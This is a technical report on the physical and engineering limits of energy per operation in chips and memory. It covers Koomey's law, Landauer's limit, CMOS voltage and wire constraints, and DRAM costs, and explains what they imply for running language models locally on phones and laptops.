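# Physical limits on energy per operation and the future of local AI

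## How energy sets what a device can compute

The energy efficiency of computing is the amount of calculation a machine performs for each joule of electricity it uses. Its inverse, energy per operation, is the number of joules a chip uses for one arithmetic operation. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the electronic computers of the 1940s used about 100 J per useful operation, while recent AI chips use around a picojoule, a trillionth of a joule. That improvement made laptops and phones possible.

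The most capable AI systems run in data centers, and people use them over the internet. Smaller ones already run on phones, laptops and gaming PCs. How capable these smaller systems can become depends largely on how much computation the device gets from each joule, because its battery and cooling have little room to grow.

### Power and heat

A processor turns nearly all the electricity it draws into heat. A chip that draws 10 W gives off about 10 joules of heat every second, and the device must shed heat at the same rate or keep getting hotter. A data center can pump liquid coolant past its chips, but a phone has no fan and sheds heat only through its glass and metal body, which someone is usually holding. *EnerInfer* (Zou, Liu et al., 2026) gives 42°C as the temperature that the back of a phone should stay below.

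When a phone gets too hot, its control software slows the chip by lowering its clock frequency, the rate at which it steps through its work. In *LLM Inference at the Edge*, Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues (2026) ran one small AI model repeatedly on several devices. An iPhone 16 Pro lost roughly 40% of its peak speed within three runs, and a Samsung Galaxy S24 Ultra lost about 15% over twenty. *Sustainability Is Not Linear* (2026) reports that slowing down can also increase the total energy used in a long session, because the job takes longer and the device draws power throughout.

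If a device can dissipate only 5 W, it cannot gain speed by drawing more power, so it must use fewer joules per operation or need fewer operations.

### What a language model computes

The AI systems considered here are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They read and write text in tokens, which are often short words or parts of words. To compute the next token, a model combines the text so far with its weights, also called parameters, which are learned numbers that often run into the billions.

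Training sets a model's weights by adjusting them over an enormous body of text until the model's predictions are good. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, estimates that a recent training run for a top model took around 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single sum or product of two numbers. Running the finished model takes far less, about 10^14 operations for one chatbot reply. Nvidia's H100, a common data center chip, reaches at most 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP per joule (FLOP/J), according to figures in Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). A 100 W desktop chip with that efficiency would take more than 20,000 years to do the training run and less than a second to do the arithmetic for the reply. Local AI is therefore a matter of running models that have already been trained.

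A chip's advertised FLOP/J is only a rough guide to the energy an answer uses, because arithmetic accounts for just part of it. The reply's 10^14 operations would use about 70 J on an H100 at peak efficiency, while Ostrovsky estimates 0.6 watt-hours, or 2,160 J, for a free chatbot's answer to a 100-word prompt. The thirtyfold difference includes cooling, moving data between the chip and its memory, and a share of the energy used to develop the model.

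The more useful unit is energy per token, which is the joules a device spends to produce one token, including memory traffic. A model processes the prompt in large chunks, then writes its answer one token at a time, going through its weights again for each one. On the phones, laptop and development board that Zou and colleagues studied, reading the prompt was 15 to 25 times faster than writing, so writing accounts for most of the energy in ordinary use.

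The energy needed to generate each token depends heavily on how many weights the model uses and how many bits each one takes up. Some models use only a fraction of their weights for any given token. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B uses 22 billion of its 235 billion, though all of them still have to sit in memory. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, commonly 4 instead of 16, which shrinks the model about fourfold with little loss of quality. At 4 bits, a model with 1.5 billion weights takes up less than a gigabyte.

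Here, a local device is a phone, laptop, desktop or home server that runs a model without a data center. It needs an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. *Intelligence Per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues) limits local models to 20 billion active parameters. The frontier means the most capable models at a given date.

### Speed and energy from the same number

Two equations connect all this to what a device can do:

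tokens per second = power available ÷ energy per token

energy per task = tokens per task × energy per token

A phone that can sustain 5 W, running a model that uses 0.5 J per token, writes 10 tokens per second, about twice the average reading speed of 4.8 tokens per second. A 500-token answer takes 50 seconds and 250 J. A phone battery holds about 15 watt-hours, or 54,000 J, which is enough for around 200 such answers if the phone does nothing else. If the model writes 10,000 tokens of working before it answers a hard problem, that working takes 17 minutes and 5,000 J, and the battery is empty after about ten problems. A model that needs ten times the energy per token would write only one token per second on the same phone, and regaining the speed would require a more efficient chip or a leaner model.

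The measurements by Tummalapalli and colleagues fit the speed equation well. A Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, with a small AI accelerator attached drew 1.87 W and generated 6.9 tokens per second, or 0.27 J per token. A laptop graphics chip running the same model drew 34.1 W and generated 131.7 tokens per second, or 0.26 J per token. The published figure for the laptop is 0.297 J, and the two seconds it spent processing the prompt would account for most of the difference. The laptop was 19 times faster almost entirely because it drew 18 times the power.

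However, a chip's energy per token depends on how fast it runs. Higher clock frequencies need higher voltages, and power rises with the square of the voltage, so the last bit of speed takes a disproportionate amount of energy. Zou and colleagues found that phones by default run both the AI processor and the memory at full speed while a model is writing. Giving up 20% of the speed improved energy efficiency by 40% in one of their tests, and the most energy-efficient setting improved it by 70%. Most people cannot read as fast as the model writes at full speed, so phones could save some energy this way without new hardware. This gain can be made only once, and it is modest next to the factors of ten and a hundred discussed below.

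The number of tokens per task can vary just as much. Given the same request for an essay, the model wrote 564 tokens on the Raspberry Pi and 1,789 on the laptop, apparently because the software formatted the text differently. The laptop used about 530 J and the Raspberry Pi about 150 J, although their energy per token was nearly the same. In *Energy Use of AI Inference*, Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues expect token demand to increase substantially with reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps, and agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. If a chip halves the energy per token but a task takes twice as many tokens, the task still uses the same amount of energy.

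### Koomey's law

The long rise in operations per joule is called Koomey's law, after the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey. Koomey (2011), in *Technology Review reported today on our computing efficiency trends analysis*, put the doubling time at about 1.5 years from 1946 on and credited the trend with making mobile computers possible. For the years after 2000, Koomey (2016), in *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time*, gives a longer doubling time of 2.6 years, and Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, cite 2.7.

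Koomey blames the end of Dennard scaling. For decades, manufacturers could lower a transistor's voltage as they shrank it, so a chip could hold more transistors without running hotter. This stopped working around 2000 because voltages could not fall much further without the transistors leaking current. Chipmakers responded by putting several slower, lower-power processors on one chip. The National Academies' *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) warned that the chip's total power limit would soon cap that approach too.

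Peak efficiency has improved more slowly than efficiency in idle and standby modes, but it is the relevant measure for local AI because a language model keeps the chip and memory busy for as long as the answer takes. Koomey and Sam Naffziger of the chipmaker AMD argued in the magazine Electronic Design that peak efficiency matters less than it seems to, since most computers run at full speed only 1 to 2% of the time and idle and standby efficiency was still improving quickly. This is a fair point about tasks such as email and spreadsheets.

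The energy efficiency of AI chips has doubled faster than every 2.7 years. The research group Epoch AI found in 2024 that leading chips had become 40% more efficient each year, or twice as efficient every two years. The newest estimate, in *To Store or To Regenerate?* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), divides the rated power of data center chips by their peak speed. At 16-bit precision (FP16), the energy for a trillion operations fell by about 31% a year, which doubles efficiency about every 1.9 years. It was 14.14 J in 2016, 1.28 J in 2020 and 0.44 J in 2024.

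Across those three chips, efficiency rose elevenfold in the first four years and less than threefold in the next four. Much of the early gain came from adding circuits dedicated to multiplying matrices, which is most of a language model's arithmetic, and designers can add those only once. From 2020 to 2024, efficiency doubled every 2.6 years, which matches Koomey's slower rate. Two endpoints are weak evidence of a trend, and the full fit uses more chips than these three, but the 31% is an unreliable guide to future gains because much of it came from those circuits.

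Zheng and colleagues also find a faster decline, about 42% a year, if each chip runs at the lowest precision it supports. Part of that comes from using fewer bits per number, and there are not many bits left to remove. The differences between these rates look small and compound into very large ones:

| What the trend describes | Doubling time | Gain after ten years at that pace |
|---|---|---|
| Computers, 1946 to 2000 | 1.5 years | about 100× |
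| Computers at peak output, since 2000 | 2.6 to 2.7 years | 13× to 14× |
| Leading AI chips, FP16 | about 2 years | about 30× |
| AI chips, FP16, 2020 to 2024 only | 2.6 years | about 14× |
| AI chips at their lowest precision, 2016 to 2024 | 1.3 years | about 230× |

The old law predicts energy efficiency seven times higher a decade from now than the current one does. Neither trend can continue forever. Ho and colleagues estimate that conventional chips have roughly a 200-fold improvement left, which would still leave them well short of the Landauer limit, the least heat physics allows for erasing one bit.

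### Two meanings of "frontier-level"

Asking whether frontier-level reasoning will run on a local device can mean either whether a home machine will match today's best models some years from now, or whether it can match the best models of its own day. EXAONE 4.0 32B, an open-weight model from LG that fits on one gaming graphics card, came out in July 2025 and scored 74% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. It nearly matched the 75% scored by OpenAI's o1, a frontier model released seven months earlier, in December 2024. But xAI's Grok 4, released the same month as EXAONE, scored 87%.

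These scores come from a comparison by Epoch AI, which concluded that one top gaming card could run models equal to the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier. The data end in August 2025, and the real lag may be somewhat longer because developers of small models are more likely to tune them to the tests. In a talk published by AI Engineer (2026), Ahmad Osman made another forecast of the first kind. He predicted that by late 2027 a 32 GB gaming card would run a smaller model as capable as GLM 5.2, then one of the largest open models. His forecast relies only on better models, not better chips, because the card he named, the RTX 5090, was already on sale.

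The evidence on the second meaning is less encouraging. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models of any size have trailed the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, by an average of four months. *How far behind are open models* presents evidence that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests suggest. Many of the strongest open models are also too big for a home machine. At 4 bits per weight, Qwen3-235B needs almost 120 GB, several times the memory of a gaming graphics card.

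Better chips may not close this gap, because data centers get them too. At equal energy per token, an operator with a thousand times the power can produce a thousand times the tokens, or run a much larger model. Budgets for frontier models are also growing. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that training compute for frontier models is growing fivefold a year, while chip efficiency is growing about 1.4-fold. A local device would match the frontier of its day only if extra computation stopped adding much capability. The history of the personal computer suggests that a local device may not need to match it. Saad-Falcon and colleagues point out that PCs never beat mainframes on raw performance, but became efficient enough to do what their owners needed.

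Compute governance, meaning policy that steers AI by tracking or limiting computing hardware, works best on capabilities that need a data center. If those capabilities reach home machines a year or two later, the policy provides only temporary control, and how long it lasts depends on how efficient chips and models are.

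## How far conventional chips can still improve

Nearly all present chips use CMOS (complementary metal-oxide semiconductor) technology, which builds logic circuits from pairs of transistors. A CMOS chip represents each bit as a small electric charge, and when the bit changes, the energy of that charge turns to heat. Ho and colleagues think these chips can still improve 200-fold, an estimate that depends on how little heat each change can produce and how few changes an arithmetic operation needs. Frank and Edwards (2023) start from the same physics in *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS*, but put conventional chips only about ten times from their limit.

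### The least heat for one bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that a machine must give off heat whenever it loses information. DeBenedictis, Frank and colleagues retrace his reasoning in *A Path Toward Ultra-Low-Energy Computing*. Suppose a device could be in either of two states, and an operation puts it in the same final state whichever one it started in. The starting state can't be worked out from the final state, so the device's entropy, which measures how many possibilities are open, has gone down. The second law of thermodynamics does not let total entropy fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much entropy as the device lost, and they gain it as heat.

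For a bit that was equally likely to be 0 or 1, the minimum heat is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvins. At 300 K, a warm room, it comes to:

1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693 = 2.9 × 10^-21 J

Ho and colleagues give the Landauer limit as 4 × 10^-21 J, which is closer to kT than to the correct value, kT ln 2, but their other uncertainties are so much larger that the error makes no difference.

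Ordinary logic gates lose information. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1, so a 0 could have come from any of the other three input combinations. If all four combinations are equally likely, the inputs carry 2 bits and the output carries 0.81, so the gate loses 1.19 bits and must release at least 3.4 × 10^-21 J. DeBenedictis and colleagues add that a gate which nearly always receives the same inputs loses much less than a bit, so its minimum is lower. A computation that never merges two states has no minimum, but conventional chips do not compute that way.

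An H100 uses about 7 × 10^-13 J for one FP16 operation, which is 250 million times the Landauer limit. Most of this gap exists for good reasons.

### Why a working switch needs more

Heat makes electrons move at random, with typical energies around kT, or 4.1 × 10^-21 J at 300 K. A bit held in place by only a few kT will sometimes flip by accident. The chance of a flip falls roughly as e^(-E/kT), where E is the energy holding the bit in place, so every extra 2.3 kT makes errors about ten times rarer.

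A chip switches so often that errors must be extremely rare per switch. The H100 has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.83 billion cycles a second. If a tenth of its transistors switch in each cycle, it makes about 1.5 × 10^19 switches a second. Limiting it to one accidental error a year would take about 61 kT per switch. Transistors also vary, so a real chip needs some margin. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues, 2026) puts the practical floor for dependable logic at about 100 kT, or 0.4 attojoules (1 aJ = 10^-18 J).

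Ho and colleagues let the energy per switch range from 0.03 aJ to 1 aJ, or roughly 7 to 240 kT, which is slightly wider than the range of published estimates they reviewed. The low end is very optimistic, because at 7 kT about one switch in 1,400 would go wrong, and an operation that needs 30 switches would fail 2% of the time. A language model might tolerate some of these errors in its arithmetic, and Mamaluy and colleagues note that neural networks tolerate errors well enough to run below the 100 kT floor. The circuits that control the chip and address its memory are less tolerant of errors.

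Today's transistors still use far more energy than this floor. Mamaluy and colleagues simulated the newest type, the gate-all-around transistor, in which the gate (the electrode that turns the current on and off) surrounds the channel that carries the current. In their simulations, one switch takes 30 to 50 aJ, about a hundred times the floor.

### Counting the switches and the wires

Ho and colleagues estimate the energy of a single 4-bit operation (FP4) because they want an upper limit on efficiency, and fewer bits need fewer switches. They count 368 transistors in a published design for a 4-bit multiplier with 16 AND gates and 12 adders. They round this down to 300 because designers can often save a few transistors by laying out the circuit as a whole. With a tenth of the transistors switching at any moment, an operation takes 30 switches, which is their lower bound. Their upper bound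 of 3,000 assumes ten times as many transistors, to cover control circuits, with all or nearly all of them switching.

The extra factor of ten seems realistic, judging by the H100. That chip has 148,000 transistors for each FP16 operation it completes per cycle (its transistor count times its clock speed, divided by its FP16 speed). Even if only a third of these serve FP16 arithmetic, that is ten times the roughly 4,800 that a bare 16-bit multiplier would need.

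Switches have to send their results somewhere, and the wires use energy too. To send a 1, the chip charges a wire up to its supply voltage, and to send a 0 it lets the charge drain away. Each round trip turns C × V² into heat, where C is the wire's capacitance (how much charge it takes per volt) and V is the voltage. Transistors have used less energy as they shrank, but the capacitance of a millimeter of wire has barely changed, so wires have taken a growing share. Ho and colleagues cite a 2004 study that found wires responsible for about half of a processor's switching power, and think the share has probably risen since. Their full formula adds the two parts:

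E = Q_S·N_T + C_L·L·N·V²

Q_S is the energy per switch, and N_T is the number of switches per operation. C_L is the capacitance of a meter of wire, L is the average length of wire to charge, N is the number of wires per operation, and V is the supply voltage.

| Quantity | Low | Geometric midpoint | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q_S, energy per switch | 3 × 10^-20 J | 1.7 × 10^-19 J | 10^-18 J |
| N_T, switches per operation | 30 | 300 | 3,000 |
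| C_L, wire capacitance per meter | 2 × 10^-11 F | 6.3 × 10^-11 F | 2 × 10^-10 F |
| L, average wire length | 12.5 nm | 49 nm | 190 nm |
| N, wires per operation | 30 | 300 | 3,000 |
| V, supply voltage | 0.1 V | 0.245 V | 0.6 V |

The number of wires has the same range as the number of switches because each switch has to charge at least one wire.

The upper value for capacitance is today's, which industry reports show did not change from 2007 to 2022. Better insulation between wires could lower it, but by at most a factor of four, because silicon dioxide stores only about four times as much charge as empty space. Even that would be hard to achieve, since IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems 2020 Update More Moore* (2020) describes porous insulators that are too weak to survive manufacturing and tend to peel off. The tenfold improvement at the low end of the range is optimistic.

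Ho and colleagues estimate wire length from the H100's power use. If its entire 700 W went into charging wires, each switching transistor would have about 240 nm of wire, five times the distance between neighboring gates on a modern chip. They assume this ratio will hold. Their upper value, 190 nm, uses the 38 nm gate spacing that the industry roadmap projects for 2037. Their lower value assumes a transistor 2.5 nm wide with a gate 0.5 nm across, the width of a single repeating unit in a silicon crystal. No transistor that small is planned. *How to Identify Suitable Gate Dielectrics for Transistors based on Two-Dimensional Semiconductors* (2025) reproduces industry roadmap data in which gates are 14 nm long in 2025 and 12 nm long in 2031 and 2037. Names like "2 nm" have not described the size of a transistor for years, so a plan for a smaller node does not imply much shorter wires. Tom's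 Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* reports that the Belgian research center imec now emphasizes shrinking whole circuit cells to increase density.

The voltage range extends from the industry's projection of 0.6 V down to 0.1 V. The lower limit is a modeling choice, and it matters more than any other choice in the model.

### The resulting ceiling

Most of these ranges span a factor of ten or more, so the natural midpoint is the geometric one, the square root of the low value times the high value. Putting the midpoints into the formula gives:

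transistors: 1.7 × 10^-19 × 300 = 5 × 10^-17 J

wires: 6.3 × 10^-11 × 4.9 × 10^-8 × 300 × 0.245² = 5.6 × 10^-17 J

The total is about 1.1 × 10^-16 J per operation, or 9 × 10^15 FP4 operations per joule.

Ho and colleagues' actual estimate is 4.7 × 10^15, about half as much. They drew random values from all the ranges many times, calculated the efficiency for each draw and took the geometric mean. This is lower than the midpoint calculation because the total is a sum of two terms, and the larger one dominates.

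Suppose each term could be ten times above or ten times below its midpoint. If the transistor term is low and the wire term is high, the total is still about five times the midpoint total, so the transistor improvement barely helps. The total falls a lot only if both terms are low. Over the four possible combinations, the geometric mean of the energy is a little more than twice the midpoint figure, which is about the size of the discrepancy.

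Ho and colleagues convert their ceiling to FP16 to compare it with an H100. They assume that energy rises with the square of the number of bits, so an FP16 operation uses 16 times as much energy as an FP4 one. The converted ceiling is 2.9 × 10^14 FP16/J (about 3.4 × 10^-15 J per operation), about 207 times the H100's 1.4 × 10^12 FP16/J.

The uncertainty is a factor of five in either direction at one standard deviation. Ho and colleagues summarize the remaining room for improvement as 50- to 1,000-fold, with a 50% chance that improvements stop before about 200-fold.

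Newer chips have already used up part of this room for improvement. Zheng and colleagues' figure for 2024 is 0.44 J per trillion FP16 operations, or 2.3 × 10^12 FLOP/J, which leaves room for a further improvement of about 130 times. If efficiency has kept doubling every 1.9 to 2.6 years since then, the best data center chips of late 2026 reach 4 to 5 × 10^12 FLOP/J and can still improve by 60 to 75 times. The same ceiling applies to phone chips, which use the same kind of transistor, but their starting point may be different.

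### How low the voltage can go

Energy rises with the square of the voltage, so going from 0.6 V to 0.1 V would cut it 36-fold with no other change. This is the clearest saving in the model, but physics makes it hard to lower the voltage that far.

A transistor never turns off completely, because some electrons always have enough heat energy to cross the barrier that is supposed to stop them. At 300 K, lowering the gate voltage by 60 mV reduces this leakage by at most a factor of ten. The 60 mV is the thermal voltage (kT divided by the charge of an electron) multiplied by the natural logarithm of 10. Actual transistors need slightly more, 65 to 72 mV according to the industry roadmap. A supply of 0.6 V gives ten steps of 60 mV, so the current when the transistor is on could in principle be 10^10 times the current when it is off. At 0.1 V, the ratio is at most 46.

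Robert Swanson and James Meindl showed in 1972 that a CMOS circuit needs at least about 36 mV to distinguish a 0 from a 1. At that voltage, a transistor's on current is only four times its off current. Ho and colleagues doubt that complex circuits could work at this voltage, because the error correction would probably cancel the energy savings.

They also cite more practical estimates, both within their range of 0.1 to 0.6 V. A 2005 analysis of a 16-bit multiplier found that it used the least energy at about 0.2 V. A 2022 paper in Science argued for at least 0.5 V, with 0.2 V to keep the off current low and 0.3 V to deliver enough current when the transistor is on.

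Off current, or leakage, is the main reason that 0.2 V beats 0.1 V, but Ho and colleagues leave it out of their model. This looks reasonable for modern transistors. An H100's 80 billion transistors would waste 520 W through leakage if they were an older type that leaks 10 nA each, but only about 0.01 W as FinFETs, the type that replaced it, whose gates stand around a raised channel. However, the model combines these very low leakage figures with a 0.1 V supply. At that voltage, a transistor's on current is at most 46 times its off current, so a transistor that leaks this little would take far too long to charge the next gate. Designers can speed it up by lowering the threshold voltage at which it turns on, but this also raises the leakage.

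A rough calculation shows how much energy leakage adds. Ho and colleagues give about 100 picoseconds for a transistor to switch, and a cycle at the H100's clock speed lasts 546 picoseconds. If a tenth of the transistors switch per cycle, each switch is accompanied by about 55 switching times' worth of leakage, most of it in idle transistors. With an on current 46 times the off current, leakage uses more energy than switching. At 0.2 V the on current is about 2,150 times the off current, and leakage adds less than 3% to the switching energy.

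The table below applies the formula at different voltages and includes leakage. It keeps the midpoint of 300 switches per FP4 operation but uses hardware values close to what manufacturers plan: the 64-attofarad gate capacitance that Mamaluy and colleagues calculated for a current transistor, present wire capacitance, and 190 nm of wire.

| Supply voltage | Largest possible ratio of on to off current | Efficiency compared with an H100 |
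|---|---|---|
| 0.6 V | 10,000,000,000 | 4× |
| 0.5 V | about 200,000,000 | 6× |
| 0.3 V | 100,000 | 16× |
| 0.2 V | about 2,150 | 36× |
| 0.1 V | about 46 | 67× |

Without a large drop in voltage, most of the 200-fold improvement disappears. Getting it back would take much smaller gates and shorter wires, or arithmetic circuits with fewer switches than the midpoint.

Manufacturers plan only a small drop in supply voltage. The roadmap data lists 0.65 V for 2025 and 0.6 V for both 2031 and 2037, and *Compact Modeling of Oxide-Semiconductor, 2D Material, Carbon Nanotube, and Cryogenic Transistors* (2026) takes 0.6 V from the 2023 roadmap for the 1.5 nm node. Existing transistors can run at a lower voltage, but they become slower and errors become more common. *Synthesis of signal processing algorithms with constraints on minimal parallelism* (2025) notes that error-correcting codes, or repeating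 a calculation and taking a vote, use up part of the energy saved. According to *The Incredible Shrinking Transistor*, reducing energy much further requires a new kind of transistor that works below 0.3 V and is still reasonably fast.

### Precision and distance

The assumption that energy grows with the square of the precision comes from how a simple multiplier works. It combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other, so a 4-bit multiplier needs 16 AND gates and a 16-bit one needs 256. Other parts of a chip grow more slowly. For example, doubling the number of bits only doubles the number of wires needed to carry them. If total energy rose in proportion to the number of bits, an FP16 operation would use four times as much energy as an FP4 one, and the ceiling would be about 840 times the H100's efficiency instead of 207. The square rule is therefore the cautious choice. However,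 much of the benefit of 4-bit arithmetic is available now, so it can't be counted as a future gain for models that already use 4-bit weights.

Counting only short wires has the opposite effect, probably a larger one, and makes the ceiling on efficiency too high. Ho and colleagues treat the wires inside the arithmetic unit as typical of the whole chip, although they know that data also has to arrive from elsewhere. According to their own table, sending one bit across a present-day chip takes about 600 femtojoules (6 × 10^-13 J), or about 175 times the energy of a complete FP16 operation at their ceiling. Sending a 16-bit number across the chip would therefore take as much energy as 2,800 operations, so the chip would have to reuse each number thousands of times per trip before arithmetic used more energy than transport. Lower voltages would also reduce the energy used by long wires, but transport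 would still take far more energy than arithmetic. Fetching data from external memory takes even more.

The ceiling is best read as a limit on arithmetic alone, for numbers that are already in the right place.

### The Sandia estimate

Frank and Edwards look at a different quantity, the energy to switch one logic node, meaning a small gate together with the wiring and gates it drives. Their figures come from the 2022 International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), the industry's shared forecast, published by IEEE. In that forecast, this energy levels off near 0.2 femtojoules (200 aJ) around 2030.

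Only about a twofold improvement remains between 2022 and the end of that roadmap. After a further fourfold improvement, thermal noise starts to interfere with the transistor channels. Together, these make up the eightfold gap that the slides round up to about ten. Frank and Edwards conclude that the remaining improvement is between 2 and 12 times, depending on how far the voltage can drop below its planned level.

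A logic node uses 30 to 40 times as much energy as the channels at its center. The rest goes into unwanted capacitance in and around the transistors, the wires, and the gates that the node drives. Thermal noise therefore limits how far the channel's energy can shrink while the node still uses far more energy than thermodynamics requires.

The estimates of 200 and 10 differ partly because they measure different things. Ho and colleagues estimate operations per joule, so their figure includes savings from simpler arithmetic circuits, which Frank and Edwards leave out. Historically, such savings have been as important as better transistors. Frank and Edwards compare ASCI Red, the top supercomputer of 1997, with Frontier, which led the rankings in 2022. Frontier does about 41,600 times as many operations per joule, and they attribute a factor of 200 to better devices and a factor of 208 to better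 architecture.

AI chips have less left to gain from using fewer switches per operation, however. If a tenth of the H100's transistors switch in each cycle, it uses about 14,800 switches per FP16 operation. The midpoint of Ho and colleagues' range corresponds to 4,800, about a third as many. The remaining factor of 67 in their estimate has to come from reducing the energy of each switch and its wire from about 48 aJ to 0.7 aJ. Frank and Edwards allow a factor of only 2 to 12 for this reduction, so the two estimates conflict.

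The two estimates differ mostly because they assume different capacitances. The upper end of the Sandia range and the midpoint used by Ho and colleagues both correspond to a 0.245 V supply, but the first gives a 12-fold saving per switch and the second 67-fold. The remaining factor of more than five depends on gates and wires with much lower capacitance than any the industry has planned. Ho and colleagues estimate what CMOS might allow if engineers found a way to build them, while Frank and Edwards estimate what known designs can do. The Sandia figure is therefore the better guide for a phone or laptop bought in the next ten or fifteen years.

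Combining the Sandia range with a threefold reduction in switches per operation gives 6 to 36 times the H100's efficiency. This estimate is rough because it multiplies figures from two different methods, and a chip built only for language models might reduce switches by more than that. Still, reaching 200 times the H100's efficiency would require most of the optimistic assumptions to hold at once.

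### What the industry roadmap projects

The chip industry aims to cut energy per switch by at least 30% with each new manufacturing generation, but it forecasts much smaller reductions. IEEE's 2020 roadmap projected an average reduction of only about 11% per generation from 2020 to 2034, because voltage and capacitance were no longer falling as they used to. That is a 1.8-fold improvement over the five steps between six generations. Frank and Edwards read the 2022 edition as projecting a 2.03-fold improvement by 2037.

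The more recent roadmap data leads to a similar conclusion. A gate's capacitance is proportional to its width times its length, divided by the thickness of its insulation. Based on the listed dimensions, the capacitance of a high-density transistor falls by about a quarter between 2025 and 2037. Together with the small drop in voltage, this reduces its switching energy about 1.5-fold. The high-power version improves about 1.4-fold. AI chips have recently improved by this much in a little over a year.

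Manufacturers still occasionally report larger steps. In June 2026 IBM presented a chip design with stacked transistors, which it projects will be 70% more energy-efficient than the 2 nm technology it introduced in 2021 (SiliconANGLE, 2026). If finished products match that projection, the design would deliver most of a twofold gain in one step, but this would not show that several more such steps are possible.

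Density keeps improving faster than energy efficiency, which is a particular problem for small devices. On the 2022 roadmap, a given area of chip could do up to 14.6 times as much work by 2037, but its power would rise about eightfold. Frank and Edwards calculate that a chip the size of an H100 would then need 5,600 W instead of 700 W. Keeping the power constant would mean slowing a 3.18 GHz processor to about 440 MHz, and the chip would do only twice as much work as before. A data center might manage part of the extra cooling. A phone that can shed 5 W would be limited to the twofold gain, with many transistors it could not run at full speed.

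Government goals are much more ambitious than the roadmap. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Efficiency Scaling for Two Decades Research and Development Roadmap* (2024) aims for a hundredfold improvement in ten years and a thousandfold in twenty, as Mamaluy and colleagues describe it. They conclude that better digital switches alone cannot meet these goals. One 8-bit multiply-and-add takes thousands of switching events, and even the most efficient digital version uses about 0.1 picojoules in logic, which is at the top of the range they associate with the department's targets.

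By the Sandia figures, including the threefold saving in switches, a 2024 AI chip could become roughly 4 to 22 times more efficient. If efficiency kept doubling every 2.6 years, chips would reach that limit between about 2029 and 2036. Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the limit would move that date to the early 2040s. Progress will probably slow well before either date, because the easiest savings come first.

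## Why memory costs more energy than arithmetic

The limits on logic apply to numbers already in the arithmetic circuits. A language model's weights are stored in DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), the main memory of a phone or PC, which is usually on separate chips from the processor. When one person runs a model on their own device, moving the weights to the processor takes far more energy than calculating with them.

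### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

A model answers a request in two phases. During prefill, it reads the prompt. All the prompt's tokens are available from the start, so the model can load a block of weights from DRAM and apply it to hundreds of tokens at once before loading the next block. During decode, it writes the answer. Each token depends on the one before it, so the model must finish one token before starting the next, and every token takes a complete pass through the active weights.

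The weights don't fit in the processor's on-chip memory, so it can't keep them between passes. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute with Mobile NPU on Smartphones* (Hao, Wei and colleagues, 2025) lists 8 MB of fast on-chip memory for the AI processor in Qualcomm's Snapdragon phone chips. A model with 8 billion weights at 4 bits each takes up 4 GB, about 500 times as much. The chip therefore reads each block of weights, uses it once, overwrites it, and reads it again for the next token.

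Each pass also reads the stored context from the key-value cache (KV cache). For every token so far, the cache holds two lists of numbers from each layer of the model, a key and a value, so that the model doesn't have to recompute them. To produce a new token, the model compares the latest token with the keys to find relevant earlier text, then takes information from the matching values. It then adds one entry to the cache.

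Atmer, Yao and colleagues (2025) simulated prefill and decode on a data-center-style chip in *Prefill vs. Decode Bottlenecks*. Arithmetic took nearly all the time in prefill but less than 20% in decode, when the chip mostly waited for memory. Above about 600 MHz, a faster clock did not speed up decode at all. This is why, in tests by Zou and colleagues, devices read prompts so much faster than they wrote answers.

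### The energy of one token

The energy for a token has a memory part and an arithmetic part:

energy per token = bits read × energy per bit + operations ÷ operations per joule

Take the model with 8 billion weights at 4 bits each. One pass reads 32 billion bits. Low-power DRAM (LPDDR), the kind in phones and many laptops, uses about 3.7 picojoules (pJ) per bit by one published figure, so the weights take:

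32 × 10^9 × 3.7 × 10^-12 = 0.118 J

Each weight needs one multiplication and one addition, for a total of 16 billion operations. At the H100's peak efficiency of 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP/J, these operations take 0.011 J. Reading the weights uses ten times as much energy as calculating with them.

In prefill, arithmetic takes more energy than memory. If 500 prompt tokens share one pass through the weights, each token's share of the read is 0.0002 J, while its arithmetic still takes 0.011 J. A prompt token then uses less than a tenth of the energy of a generated token.

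Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Any-Rate*, applied the same formula to Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and got 0.144 J per written token. Their figure is higher than 0.118 J because they counted more than the bare weights:

- The main layers hold about 7 billion weights, and each takes 4.21 bits once the tables needed to decode them are included. That is 29.4 billion bits.
- The output layer, which gives every word in the vocabulary a score, has only about half a billion weights, but they stay at 16 bits. That is 8.4 billion bits.
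- A KV cache covering 1,024 tokens adds 1.1 billion bits.

Reading the total of 38.9 billion bits at 3.7 pJ per bit takes 0.144 J. The output layer holds 7% of the weights the model reads but 22% of the bits, so storing it at 4 bits as well would cut the total by about 16%.

Lee, Shin and colleagues estimate that arithmetic uses less than 1% of the energy, partly because they assume a specialized accelerator about 60 times as efficient as an H100. At the H100's efficiency, arithmetic would use about 7%. Their equation also gives 0.120 J for Llama 2 7B at 4 bits, close to the 0.123 J that the designers of one accelerator reported. The match is weak support for the equation, because the designers also modeled their memory energy rather than measuring it.

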